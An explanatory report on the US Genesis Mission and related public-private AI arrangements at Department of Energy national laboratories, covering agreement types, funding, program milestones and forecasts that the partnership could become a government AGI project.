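# Public-private AI consortia at US national laboratories and federal sites

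## National laboratories, federal sites and the agreements that join them to firms

Since 2025 the United States government has been bringing AI companies into its national laboratories and onto its land. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and much of its physical science, oversees all 17 laboratories. The companies provide AI models, chips, cloud computing and staff, while the government provides supercomputers, scientific data, building sites and a list of problems it wants solved. The main program is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up science with AI. Other projects include supercomputers that private partners help finance and plans for commercial data centers on former nuclear sites.

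These arrangements rest on a mixture of agreements rather than a single law or contract, and some of the agreements bind the parties to almost nothing. It is unclear what the arrangements will become. They could turn into a single public-private body chartered by Congress. COMSAT, the satellite company that Congress authorized in 1962, is a precedent.

### What each side wants from the other

The clearest example of what firms contribute is their pledges to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the membership body through which outside organizations join the program. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) put these pledges at more than $800 million, in the form of computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson,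 2026). These contributions are in kind, made up of AI tools and computing credits rather than cash. The chipmaker Nvidia committed $1 billion, its rival AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, committed the remaining $700 million.

The government has a practical reason to want such help. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, but the order that launched the program committed no money to it, as McKenzie noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). McKenzie also cited a *Science* article in which Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that the work would need both public and private funding and proposed joint investment in computing.

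In return, the government can offer data and facilities that are hard to buy elsewhere. In the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called the federal scientific datasets the largest collection of their kind in the world. OpenAI says in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it wants scientists to try its models on real problems, alongside instruments and simulations that only the laboratories have. More than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories did so at a single event. OpenAI has also installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers across the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's account emphasizes science, but the company presumably also values a large public customer and a good reputation in Washington.

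Data center developers want land with room for power plants next to the computers. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible federal sites in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), and a few months later it chose four of them in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie warned in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) that federal and state requirements still apply to both the data centers and their power plants, and that construction may go more slowly than politicians hope.

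### How a national laboratory works

In nearly every case, the government owns the laboratory and a university, company or nonprofit runs it under contract. The National Laboratory Directors' Council (2021) lists Princeton University as the operator of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, the nonprofit Battelle Memorial Institute as the operator of Pacific Northwest, and the company Triad National Security as the operator of Los Alamos. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself.

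This arrangement rests on the management and operating contract. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the department sets the research objectives and keeps control of security, safety and spending, while the contractor runs the laboratory day to day. Several of these contracts had a base term of five years, with up to 15 more that the contractor could earn. Stanford University has held the contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962, and Battelle has held the one for Pacific Northwest since 1965. Neither contract had been reopened to competition when the office compiled its list.

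The Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) traced the practice of employing laboratory scientists through contractors, rather than as civil servants, to a belief that federal inflexibility made it hard to recruit and keep scientific talent. That belief was already common in the Second World War. A contractor can hire on its own terms. Under this arrangement, an AI firm working with a laboratory usually deals with both the contractor whose employees do the research and the department that sponsors it.

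### What the Manhattan Project bought from industry

The model goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. The Army needed enormous factories for processes that nobody had yet run at scale, so it went to industry for people who could build them.

General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to produce plutonium. President Roosevelt had to call the firm to persuade it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer after the First World War for making gunpowder, and this time it insisted on a fee of one dollar and on leaving all patents to the government. DuPont and the Army Corps of Engineers then built the plutonium plants on a site of roughly 600 square miles at Hanford, Washington, according to the National Park Service's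 *About Hanford*.

Kellex, an offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg, designed the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Union Carbide ran it. The plant cost $512 million, and a third of it was standing before Kellex had a suitable barrier, the porous metal membrane on which the process depended. The government could order such a plant only because it was willing to bear that risk.

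Companies could leave, but the government kept the plants, laboratories and buildings. DuPont withdrew from Hanford after the war, and General Electric replaced it in 1946. Congress extended the contractor model into peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act that same year.

Officials like to compare the AI effort to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said the country was "at the start of Manhattan Project Two", Data Center Frontier reported in *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure*. In the Genesis order, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the original. The comparison may be fair about urgency, but it is misleading about ownership. In 1943 the government paid for the plants, owned them and took everything they made, while the firms supplied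 engineers and managers. A modern AI developer brings a model that it has already built and sells to others, and it still owns the model when the project ends.

### The legal forms

Six kinds of agreement matter here, and they run from a statement of good intentions to an act of Congress.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of intent to cooperate, which normally commits neither side to money or work. The department announced MOUs with 24 organizations in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI says its MOU provides for sharing information and coordinating, and leaves projects to later agreements. The wording varies among signatories. FedScoop reported that Radical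 AI, a New York company with no active project at the department, negotiated the text of its MOU to fit the firm's specialty.

The Genesis Mission Consortium also gives its members a regular forum. The Department of Energy lists four working groups, on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. By July 2026 the consortium included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, all 17 laboratories, and five NNSA plants and sites. Members such as Nvidia have made large pledges, but neither the Department of Energy's July announcement nor Wilkinson's report of the October commitments mentions a penalty for a firm that delivers less than it pledged.

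Federal law sets some of the terms of a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a federal laboratory and an outside partner may pool staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property for a specified piece of research. The partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. At a contractor-run laboratory, the parties normally need a joint work statement that fixes the project's scope and assigns rights and duties. The department has 30 days to approve it, reject it or ask for changes. The partner may keep title to inventions made solely by its own employees, and in exchange the government normally gets a free license to use them. If laboratory staff contributed to an invention, the partner has the option of an exclusive license in an agreed field. The statute contains no rule on withdrawal,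 so the parties must write their own.

An other transaction agreement is a research agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or a loan. It is defined by what it is not because no better definition existed for a long time. *Other Transaction (OT) Authority* (Halchin, 2011) found none in any statute or regulation. The department issued its own rules in January 2025, which are now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The partner pays at least half the cost where practicable, and no participant may profit from the research. Patent and data rights are negotiable, and officials may waive the government's usual right to intervene when a firm leaves an invention unused.

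The Department of Energy has so far made little use of the flexibility that its other transaction authority allows. Boyea, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *The Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority*, counted only 19 such awards since fiscal 2017, out of 16,666 awards. They also describe pilot programs for reactors and nuclear fuel, begun in 2025, in which the department used other transaction agreements that provided no funding.

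A land lease creates binding obligations for a narrower purpose, and it need not give the department any say in what a data center on the land computes. The department can grant one under the Atomic Energy Act and the law that set up the department. For the site at Idaho National Laboratory, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the department offers no funding. The developer pays to design, build, operate and decommission the project, and pays for the land mainly in cash. At Oak Ridge, the department attached a draft ground lease to its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025).

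Finally, a chartered corporation is a company that Congress creates or authorizes through a law that sets out its purpose, ownership and public duties. The department can enter into the other five arrangements under its existing powers, but it cannot create a corporation like COMSAT. Trump did not attempt to create one in the Genesis order.

| Form | Who pays | Who directs | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
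| MOU | Normally each side covers its own costs | Neither side; they only coordinate | Normally either side, at will |
| Consortium membership | Members contribute, largely in kind | The department sets the goals; members meet in working groups | Members, who join by choice |
| CRADA | The partner may give cash; the laboratory gives staff and facilities | Both, within an agreed scope | Whoever the agreement allows |
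| Other transaction agreement | The partner pays at least half of a research project, where practicable | Both, on negotiated terms | Whoever the agreement allows |
| Land lease | The tenant pays rent and building costs | The tenant runs the facility, within the lease | Neither side early, unless the lease allows it |
| Chartered corporation | Shareholders or the public, as the act provides | A board, within the purpose that Congress sets | Congress can amend or repeal the act; the company cannot drop its duties alone |

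The rows are ordered roughly by the strength of the obligation, not by the government's influence over AI. A tenant could stay on federal land for decades and keep its models entirely private, whereas laboratory scientists and a firm's engineers might work on the same model every day under a short CRADA.

### Main events, 2025 to 2026

- **February 2025:** Wright speaks of a second Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge.
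- **April 3, 2025:** The Department of Energy names 16 possible sites for AI data centers.
- **July 24, 2025:** The Department of Energy selects Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.
- **November 24, 2025:** Trump signs the order creating the Genesis Mission.
- **December 18, 2025:** The Department of Energy announces its 24 MOUs.
- **February 2026:** The Genesis Mission Consortium begins.
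- **July 22, 2026:** The Department of Energy announces the first Genesis projects and over $800 million in pledges.
- **October 8, 2026:** The White House announces the $2.4 billion in commitments from 11 companies.
- **November 20, 2026:** In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

### Four expectations

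The Energy Department describes these arrangements as a science program that the government leads and private partners support. Some forecasters think they will grow into a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Others argue for a chartered corporation like COMSAT, with private owners and public duties. Skeptics of all three views expect the firms to gain the most and to stay as independent as they are now.

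Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the agreements, including who supplies the computing power, who directs the research and who owns the results. A government that relies on donated computing credits has limited leverage over the donors. On federal land, the dispute is over whether the government, as landlord, controls anything besides the land itself. Other disagreements depend on whether a developer can stop working with the laboratories, and whether the government can exclude a developer or make one stay. Advocates of a charter must also show that Congress would pass one and that the firms would accept it.

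## The Energy Department's view: a science program with private partners

Darío Gil said in an interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) that coverage of the Genesis Mission is sometimes "overly centric on the AI", when the point is "AI for something", meaning science and engineering. Gil, who worked at IBM for more than two decades before joining the government in September 2025, said that the department asks high-energy physicists to work out what AI means for their own field, rather than telling them that AI is the most important thing in the world.

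In the Energy Department's view, AI is a kind of laboratory equipment. In an interview with Nuwer for *Darío Gil* (2026), Gil compared AI and quantum computers to the telescope and the microscope. Those instruments let people see very distant and very small things, and he expects the new ones to help people understand very complex things. An observatory can buy a telescope without merging with its maker, and in principle a laboratory can use an AI developer's model in the same way.

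The leaders' goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade would require growth of about 7% a year in a research system that Power Magazine put at a trillion dollars a year. Officials do not always define the goal the same way. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as doubling research "output", which the country could do simply by spending twice as much. FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* gives it as doubling the productivity of the research budget, which is harder because each dollar would have to yield twice as much. The department was still choosing its measures of success in December 2025. In October 2026 it launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the goal, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department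 is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Until officials settle on a measure and a baseline, nobody can tell whether the program is on track to meet its goal.

The best argument for a government program is that the necessary resources already exist but are held by different organizations. For childhood cancer, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services has patient data and a network of cancer centers, the Energy Department has the supercomputers to train models across hundreds of rare subtypes, and someone has to bring the two together. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that the Genesis Mission would be the "central hub" for this work across the government, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The firms' contributions spare the government from building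 or buying the other resources it needs.

Some official language suggests larger ambitions. At the launch, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the program would make America "the global leader in artificial intelligence", the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. By October 2026 the department was writing "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". This looks mostly like a change of vocabulary. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes simulating a fusion device, mapping geothermal reservoirs and designing microchips that survive extreme cold among the tasks for "SI". A chart in the department's March 2026 slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, shows a team called "AI Self Improvement". The team belongs to a group whose job is to make reusable software for laboratory scientists, though its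 name could be read as a sign of an AGI project.

### What Trump ordered

In Executive Order 14363, Trump divided the leadership of the mission between two officials. Wright carries out the mission within the Energy Department and sets priorities there. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The order also allows Wright to name a senior political appointee to oversee daily operations, and Gil has that job.

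Much of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, the linked system of computers, data, models and automated laboratories that Wright must build. The platform has six functions:

1. Computing power, from laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud services, for training models and running simulations.
2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate steps in research.
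3. Computational tools for prediction, simulation and design.
4. Foundation models for particular scientific fields. A foundation model is a large model that users can adapt to many tasks.
5. Secure access to datasets, whether private, federal or open, and to synthetic data that the department's computers generate.
6. Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI assists or runs by itself.

The fourth function is the most relevant to AGI. Trump asked for models for specific fields, such as materials or fusion, and did not ask for a general one. He told Wright to work with outside partners through CRADAs and similar agreements, and he created no new agency or company to coordinate them.

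### Which deadlines the department met

| Due date | Task | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national challenges | The department released 26 in February |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | The March slides list 17 infrastructure partners; completion date unclear |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets | Ten projects were under way in March; a security plan was still in preparation |
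| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Completion unclear; four robotics testbeds won funding in October |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability | The department showed a recorded demonstration on July 22 |
| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president | The department does not appear to have published a report |

The first four tasks are hard to judge because they are internal work that Wright could finish without telling the public. For example, he had to send the list of challenges to Kratsios by January 23, and the department may well have done so on time even though the public saw the list only in February. Kratsios then had 30 days to review it and coordinate a longer version with other agencies. That version seems to have taken until July, when the number of challenges rose from 26 to 33, according to GovCIO's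 *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. The additions included biomedical research, national security and space exploration.

The August deadline matters most because it required the department to show something. The department did so a month early, at a summit in Washington on July 22. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that, after several delays and false starts, the audience saw a recorded video, which disappointed some of them. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told them, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today."

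Whether the video met the order's requirement is debatable. Trump asked the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability for at least one of the national challenges, and only if money was available. FedScoop's report describes how users sign on and which tools they can reach, but does not connect them to a particular challenge. The Department of Energy's site for the American Science Cloud, a central part of the platform, has described the services that scientists are using as "early prototypes". On a generous reading, the department met its deadline because the order required only an attempt at a demonstration, though a stricter reader would want to see a scientist use the platform on a real problem.

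The annual report could settle some of this. Wright must send it to Trump through Kratsios and the budget director, and it must cover the platform's status, the results of partnerships and "measurable scientific advances". Trump did not require anyone to publish it, so the department may have met the November 24 deadline without any public sign.

### How the platform works

Researchers from laboratories, universities and companies log in through a single sign-on, using credentials from their own institution. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told FedScoop that the single sign-on was an administrative problem as well as a technical one. Researchers then go to the Model Access Gateway, choose a model and generate a key, the code that lets software use the model, without negotiating a separate purchase. From there they can use laboratory datasets, simulation agents and tools that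 connect a model to other software, or add their own tools.

The American Science Cloud is the underlying infrastructure, which the department's slides show as a stack of services. The physical resources at the bottom are the laboratories' supercomputers (including new ones that private partners help finance), experimental facilities and commercial clouds. Shared storage and secure enclaves sit above them, followed by catalogs of data and models, services for training and simulation, and finally the agents that plan and coordinate the work. A separate group, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, builds common software and prepares data. Some of its members, called "data detectives", find out what data the laboratories have and where they keep it.

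The program aims to link questions and experiments in a continuous cycle. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* recounts an example Gil gave Congress in December 2025. A scientist poses a question, and the system reserves time on a supercomputer, waits for the results and analyzes them. It then starts an experiment and uses the outcome in the next round. Gil said the department already had workflows of this kind. If they work widely, they could save researchers much waiting and routine work. This is the most concrete explanation the leaders have given of how productivity might double.

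Gil also told Congress that the platform would use many models. Some would have open weights, which anyone can download and run, and others would be classified. He had not yet decided which suppliers to use. The gateway now lets researchers choose among models, so a laboratory that dislikes one supplier's product should be able to switch without starting over.

### The research awards

In March 2026 the department invited applications for $293 million in awards, and teams could apply to either of two phases. Phase I offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months to build one AI-assisted research workflow and measure whether it did better than existing methods. After about six months, the department would decide whether each team could compete for more funding. Phase II offered larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years for ideas that had already passed that kind of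 test. The NNSA runs its security-related challenges separately.

The Genesis Mission funding opportunity drew the largest response of any in the Department of Energy's history, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In July the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than the 142 universities. Selected projects are not guaranteed a grant, because the department can still cancel during negotiations.

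Idaho National Laboratory leads the largest project, Prometheus. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reported that it is to receive $60 million over three years, four times the usual Phase II maximum, and that it aims to halve both the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of running one. Most of the other projects are small. The July awards total about $250 million, so without Prometheus the average is just under $700,000, roughly the size of a Phase I award.

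In October the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, along with six in Phase I. It put the first year's total at 297 projects, though the July and October figures add up to 296. The two rounds total about $409 million, compared with $293 million in the original request. Part of the difference may be money for later years that Congress has not yet provided.

The October projects average about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads one that will build a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of its SPARC fusion device. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads another, which will develop shared software for designing and running particle accelerators. Most of these teams will apply better tools to existing problems in their fields.

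### One project, from data to model

The University of California San Diego leads an October project on the structure of RNA. RNA is a chain-like molecule that, among other jobs, carries instructions from genes to the parts of a cell that make proteins. The chain folds, and its shape affects how long it lasts and how much protein the cell makes from it. Biologists have sequenced enormous numbers of RNA molecules but know the shapes of far fewer.

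The San Diego team therefore plans to start by making the database of RNA structures five times larger, then train AI models on it. Such models generally learn from pairs of sequences and measured shapes to predict the shapes of molecules that nobody has measured. Researchers check the predictions against structures kept out of the training data. They can then work in reverse, starting from a shape they want and searching for a sequence that would produce it. The department hopes these models will help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

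If the project succeeds, it will produce a larger database and a model that is good at RNA but cannot do unrelated work such as writing contracts or designing bridges. A commercial model from the gateway might help the team write code or plan experiments, but the project does not require its developer to merge with anyone or share its technology. The project runs for three years under the usual Phase II terms, so the RNA model may not be ready until late 2029.

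### Federal money by agency and year

Officials have announced large sums for the mission, but Congress has voted on only part of the money. AIP reported that Gil drew on more than $250 million from the Energy Department's own budget for July's awards. Congress has not voted on the department's request for next year or on other agencies' plans.

| Agency | Amount | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
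| Energy | $320 million | Announced December 2025 | Awards for the platform, models and robotics |
| Energy | Over $250 million | Announced July 2026 | 278 projects, subject to negotiation |
| Energy | $159 million | Announced October 2026 | 12 Phase II projects |
| Energy | $30 million over three years | Announced October 2026 | Four robotics testbeds |
| Energy | $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2027 | White House request, which both chambers rejected |
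| Energy | Up to about $467.8 million | Fiscal 2027 | Senate committee draft, not law |
| National Science Foundation | $380 million | Announced July 2026 | Commitment for 20 automated laboratory sites |
| National Science Foundation | Over $80 million, plus up to $100 million | Announced July 2026 | Commitments for data infrastructure and datasets |
| War (formerly Defense) | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | "On track" to commit |
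| War (formerly Defense) | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | "On track" to commit |

The figures for the National Science Foundation and the Department of War come from GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The Energy Department's four sets of awards add up to about $760 million, some of it for work that will last until 2029. That total excludes partners' pledges, now about $2.5 billion, and a separate $1 billion partnership with Japan that began in June 2026.

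The best-known number, the "more than $5 billion" that Kratsios announced in July, is the White House's total for commitments by more than 15 federal agencies. These commitments include research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and the use of facilities, and the White House gave no breakdown by agency. The total is easy to misread. Skinner (2026) reported that the 278 research projects would share up to $5 billion, about twenty times what they are due to receive.

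The known July commitments from Energy, the National Science Foundation and War come to about $2.3 billion, less than half of the $5 billion total. Science Societies also lists the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Agriculture and NASA as contributors, but gives no amounts. Some of the rest may come from existing programs under a new name, since Trump's order directs agencies to align their current AI research with the mission. More than half of the known $2.3 billion is the Department of War's plan for fiscal 2027, which had not begun when Kratsios spoke. The $5 billion is closer to a statement of what agencies intend to do than to a budget.

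Plans can also go wrong inside an agency. Scientific American reported that members of Congress had questioned Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in stalled grants at the National Science Foundation, one of the mission's main contributors.

Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House, which requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The Senate committee's draft would instead allow up to $467.8 million, about 39% of the request, for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Even that amount is uncertain, because the department is operating at fiscal 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

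### Gil's account of the first year

Gil is proud of the first year but frustrated about money. He told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that the mission is "limited by funding" and has less impact than it should. The achievements he stresses are mostly organizational. The Genesis Mission Consortium has grown to around 70 organizations, a scale that surprised him, and he believes the laboratories, companies and universities are working well together. He denies that his office has paid for the mission by diverting money from other research.

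He also told Wilkinson that preparing old scientific data for AI still needs "a huge amount of effort". Researchers cannot train a model on measurements that are in incompatible formats or that nobody has labeled. The preparation also takes staff time at the laboratories, which donated computing credits cannot provide.

Gil's larger hope is for an "Internet of Science", a phrase Zhang reports from another interview near the anniversary. The comparison suits the platform because it connects computers, instruments and datasets that stay in place and are still run by their own institutions. The internet also grew without its users or suppliers joining a single company.

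There is less evidence of scientific results. At Savannah River, researchers are using AI to study the gases that escape when workers turn nuclear waste into glass. The laboratory's director, Johney Green, told GovCIO that a better understanding could let the process run longer and cost less. At Oak Ridge, scientists are using AI with simulations to design future fusion power plants. Both are sensible uses of the technology, but the benefits are still to come. At the mission's first anniversary, most of the 297 projects were only four months past selection, and a Phase I team needs at least six months to show that its method works. It is too early to call the program a scientific success or failure, and Gil calls it a "decade-long endeavor".

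### What this view predicts

If the program's leaders are right, the Genesis Mission will keep adding projects and suppliers without becoming an AI developer itself. The portfolio already runs from particle physics to crop genetics, and the program does not aim for a single general model. Researchers would choose among commercial, open and classified models. The Department of Energy seems to want still more variety. In August 2026 it invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is listed on its program page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Firms would still compete with one another outside the laboratories. Congress would have to fund the program every year but would have no reason to charter a corporation.

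This forecast would be weaker if the department moved most of its money from hundreds of small teams to one very large training run, if most projects came to depend on a single company's model, or if officials asked rival developers to pool their staff and research under one management. None of these had happened by the end of the first year. The more immediate danger to Gil's plan is that Congress provides too little money, which would leave the laboratories with a well-designed platform and a growing dependence on what companies choose to donate.

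## The forecast that the partnership becomes a national AGI project

If the Genesis Mission develops as Gil describes it, the laboratories will keep using models from competing companies. Other forecasters doubt that such an arrangement can last once AI approaches human ability. They expect officials to start treating the most capable models as weapons and to take more control of the developers, until former rivals are working on a single government project. They made these predictions before the Genesis Mission existed, and later readers connected them to it.

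### The original forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this forecast in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He wrote that the government might deal with AI developers much as the Defense Department deals with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies, without literally nationalizing them. He expected a late, clumsy start and then a rush, as in early 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid-19 to spending trillions of dollars within weeks. The Manhattan Project also began slowly, and the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research.

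The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission soon brought the idea to Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and they wanted AI equipment to get a "DX" rating. DX is the highest priority in the federal system for defense orders, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before others.

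The recommendation set no budget and named no agency to run the program. It also defined AGI loosely, first as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought and then as systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project also relied on contracts. Under those contracts, however, the government owned the plants and everything they made, and the commission did not ask for such ownership.

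*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the process month by month. In the scenario, the government first advises the leading developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain, then guards it and finally helps to run it.

In a milder forecast, called "soft nationalization", officials add controls one at a time, from inspectors and reporting rules to board seats and approval of large training runs, until they feel secure. They take over a developer outright only as a last resort, because the largest firms are worth trillions of dollars and have built AI into the rest of their business. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the opposite extreme, in which the government develops AGI under its direct control.

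The case for a merged project has five steps, and the laboratories and federal sites could contribute something at each.

### Step 1: AI becomes militarily valuable

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could decide a war. In *AI 2027*, officials come to share this view in February 2027, when OpenBrain shows them a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies. At this stage the NNSA's laboratories could contribute weapons scientists to judge a model's advice on nuclear design and classified computers on which to test it. OpenAI's models already run on one of the laboratories' supercomputers.

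Few people in this debate dispute that AGI would have military value. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds it plausible that AGI is coming and that armed forces will need it, but denies that a state takeover follows. The United States already buys its bombers from private companies. Military value gives officials a reason to become major customers, so a forecast of a takeover needs a further reason why they would want to be in charge.

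### Step 2: Companies cannot protect it

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is enough to require a government project. The main worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy the weights from about 25 servers in under two hours. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and within months everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance.

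National laboratories have more to offer here than at any other step. Several have decades of experience with cleared staff, guarded sites and classified networks. But university researchers can log in to the Genesis platform with their own institution's credentials. According to McKenzie, Gil and Moler have also argued that scientists who use AI should open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny. A secret AGI team could work at Los Alamos, but it could not use a platform like Genesis without closing most of it.

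It is also unclear how much secrecy would achieve. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) estimated that Chinese models with downloadable weights were only three to six months behind the best closed ones. If so, guarding the weights would delay a rival but not stop it. The value of a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's systems make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so even a one-month lead would be enormous. Without such an acceleration, a month's lead would matter much less. Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development that much therefore has less reason to accept the security argument.

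### Step 3: It needs power and land

Aschenbrenner expected developers to train models on a $100 billion computing cluster by 2027 or 2028, and a trillion-dollar cluster to follow. Congress would probably have to help pay for it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that governments can commission power plants, waive environmental restrictions, redirect energy supplies and commit to buying chips years in advance. The Energy Department's four data center sites could supply the land.

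This step is now weaker, although Aschenbrenner looks prescient about investment. According to the two-year scorecard, investment in AI has exceeded the essay's projections, but private investors supplied much of that money without a national project, and at Idaho the department expects developers to pay for construction. A national project might still reach a scale that no single company could, but lack of money is not yet forcing developers to merge with the government. Difficulty getting permits and electricity might, though a lease or a faster permit would be a simpler remedy.

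### Step 4: Officials demand control

Aschenbrenner found it unthinkable that Washington would leave a chief executive in sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He wrote that special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. In *AI 2027*, the White House creates a joint committee of government officials and company leaders after a leak about OpenBrain's newest model causes a public backlash. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest.

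A national AGI project could follow the model of a national laboratory's operating contract, under which the government sets direction and a contractor handles daily management. Officials could offer an AI developer similar terms without putting its researchers on the federal payroll.

Critics worry about how the government would use such power. Forethought warns that a purely American government project would carry a greater risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship than one that several countries oversee. In *AI 2027*, some of the people in charge fantasize about taking over the world. Aschenbrenner replied that courts, the constitution and military tradition have restrained the government's power for centuries, whereas nothing comparable restrains a start-up. Both sides have a point, but they are arguing about whether state control would be good, which is separate from the forecast that it will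 happen.

The more damaging objection is that officials can gain a good deal of control while the companies stay separate. In 2026, for example, the government used export-control orders and access to models before release.

### Step 5: The efforts merge

In Aschenbrenner's account, the leading developers "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location. A national laboratory or another federal site would be the natural place for them. The chapter ends with "See you in the desert, friends", an obvious allusion to Los Alamos.

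*AI 2027* describes a more forceful version. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The other companies' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

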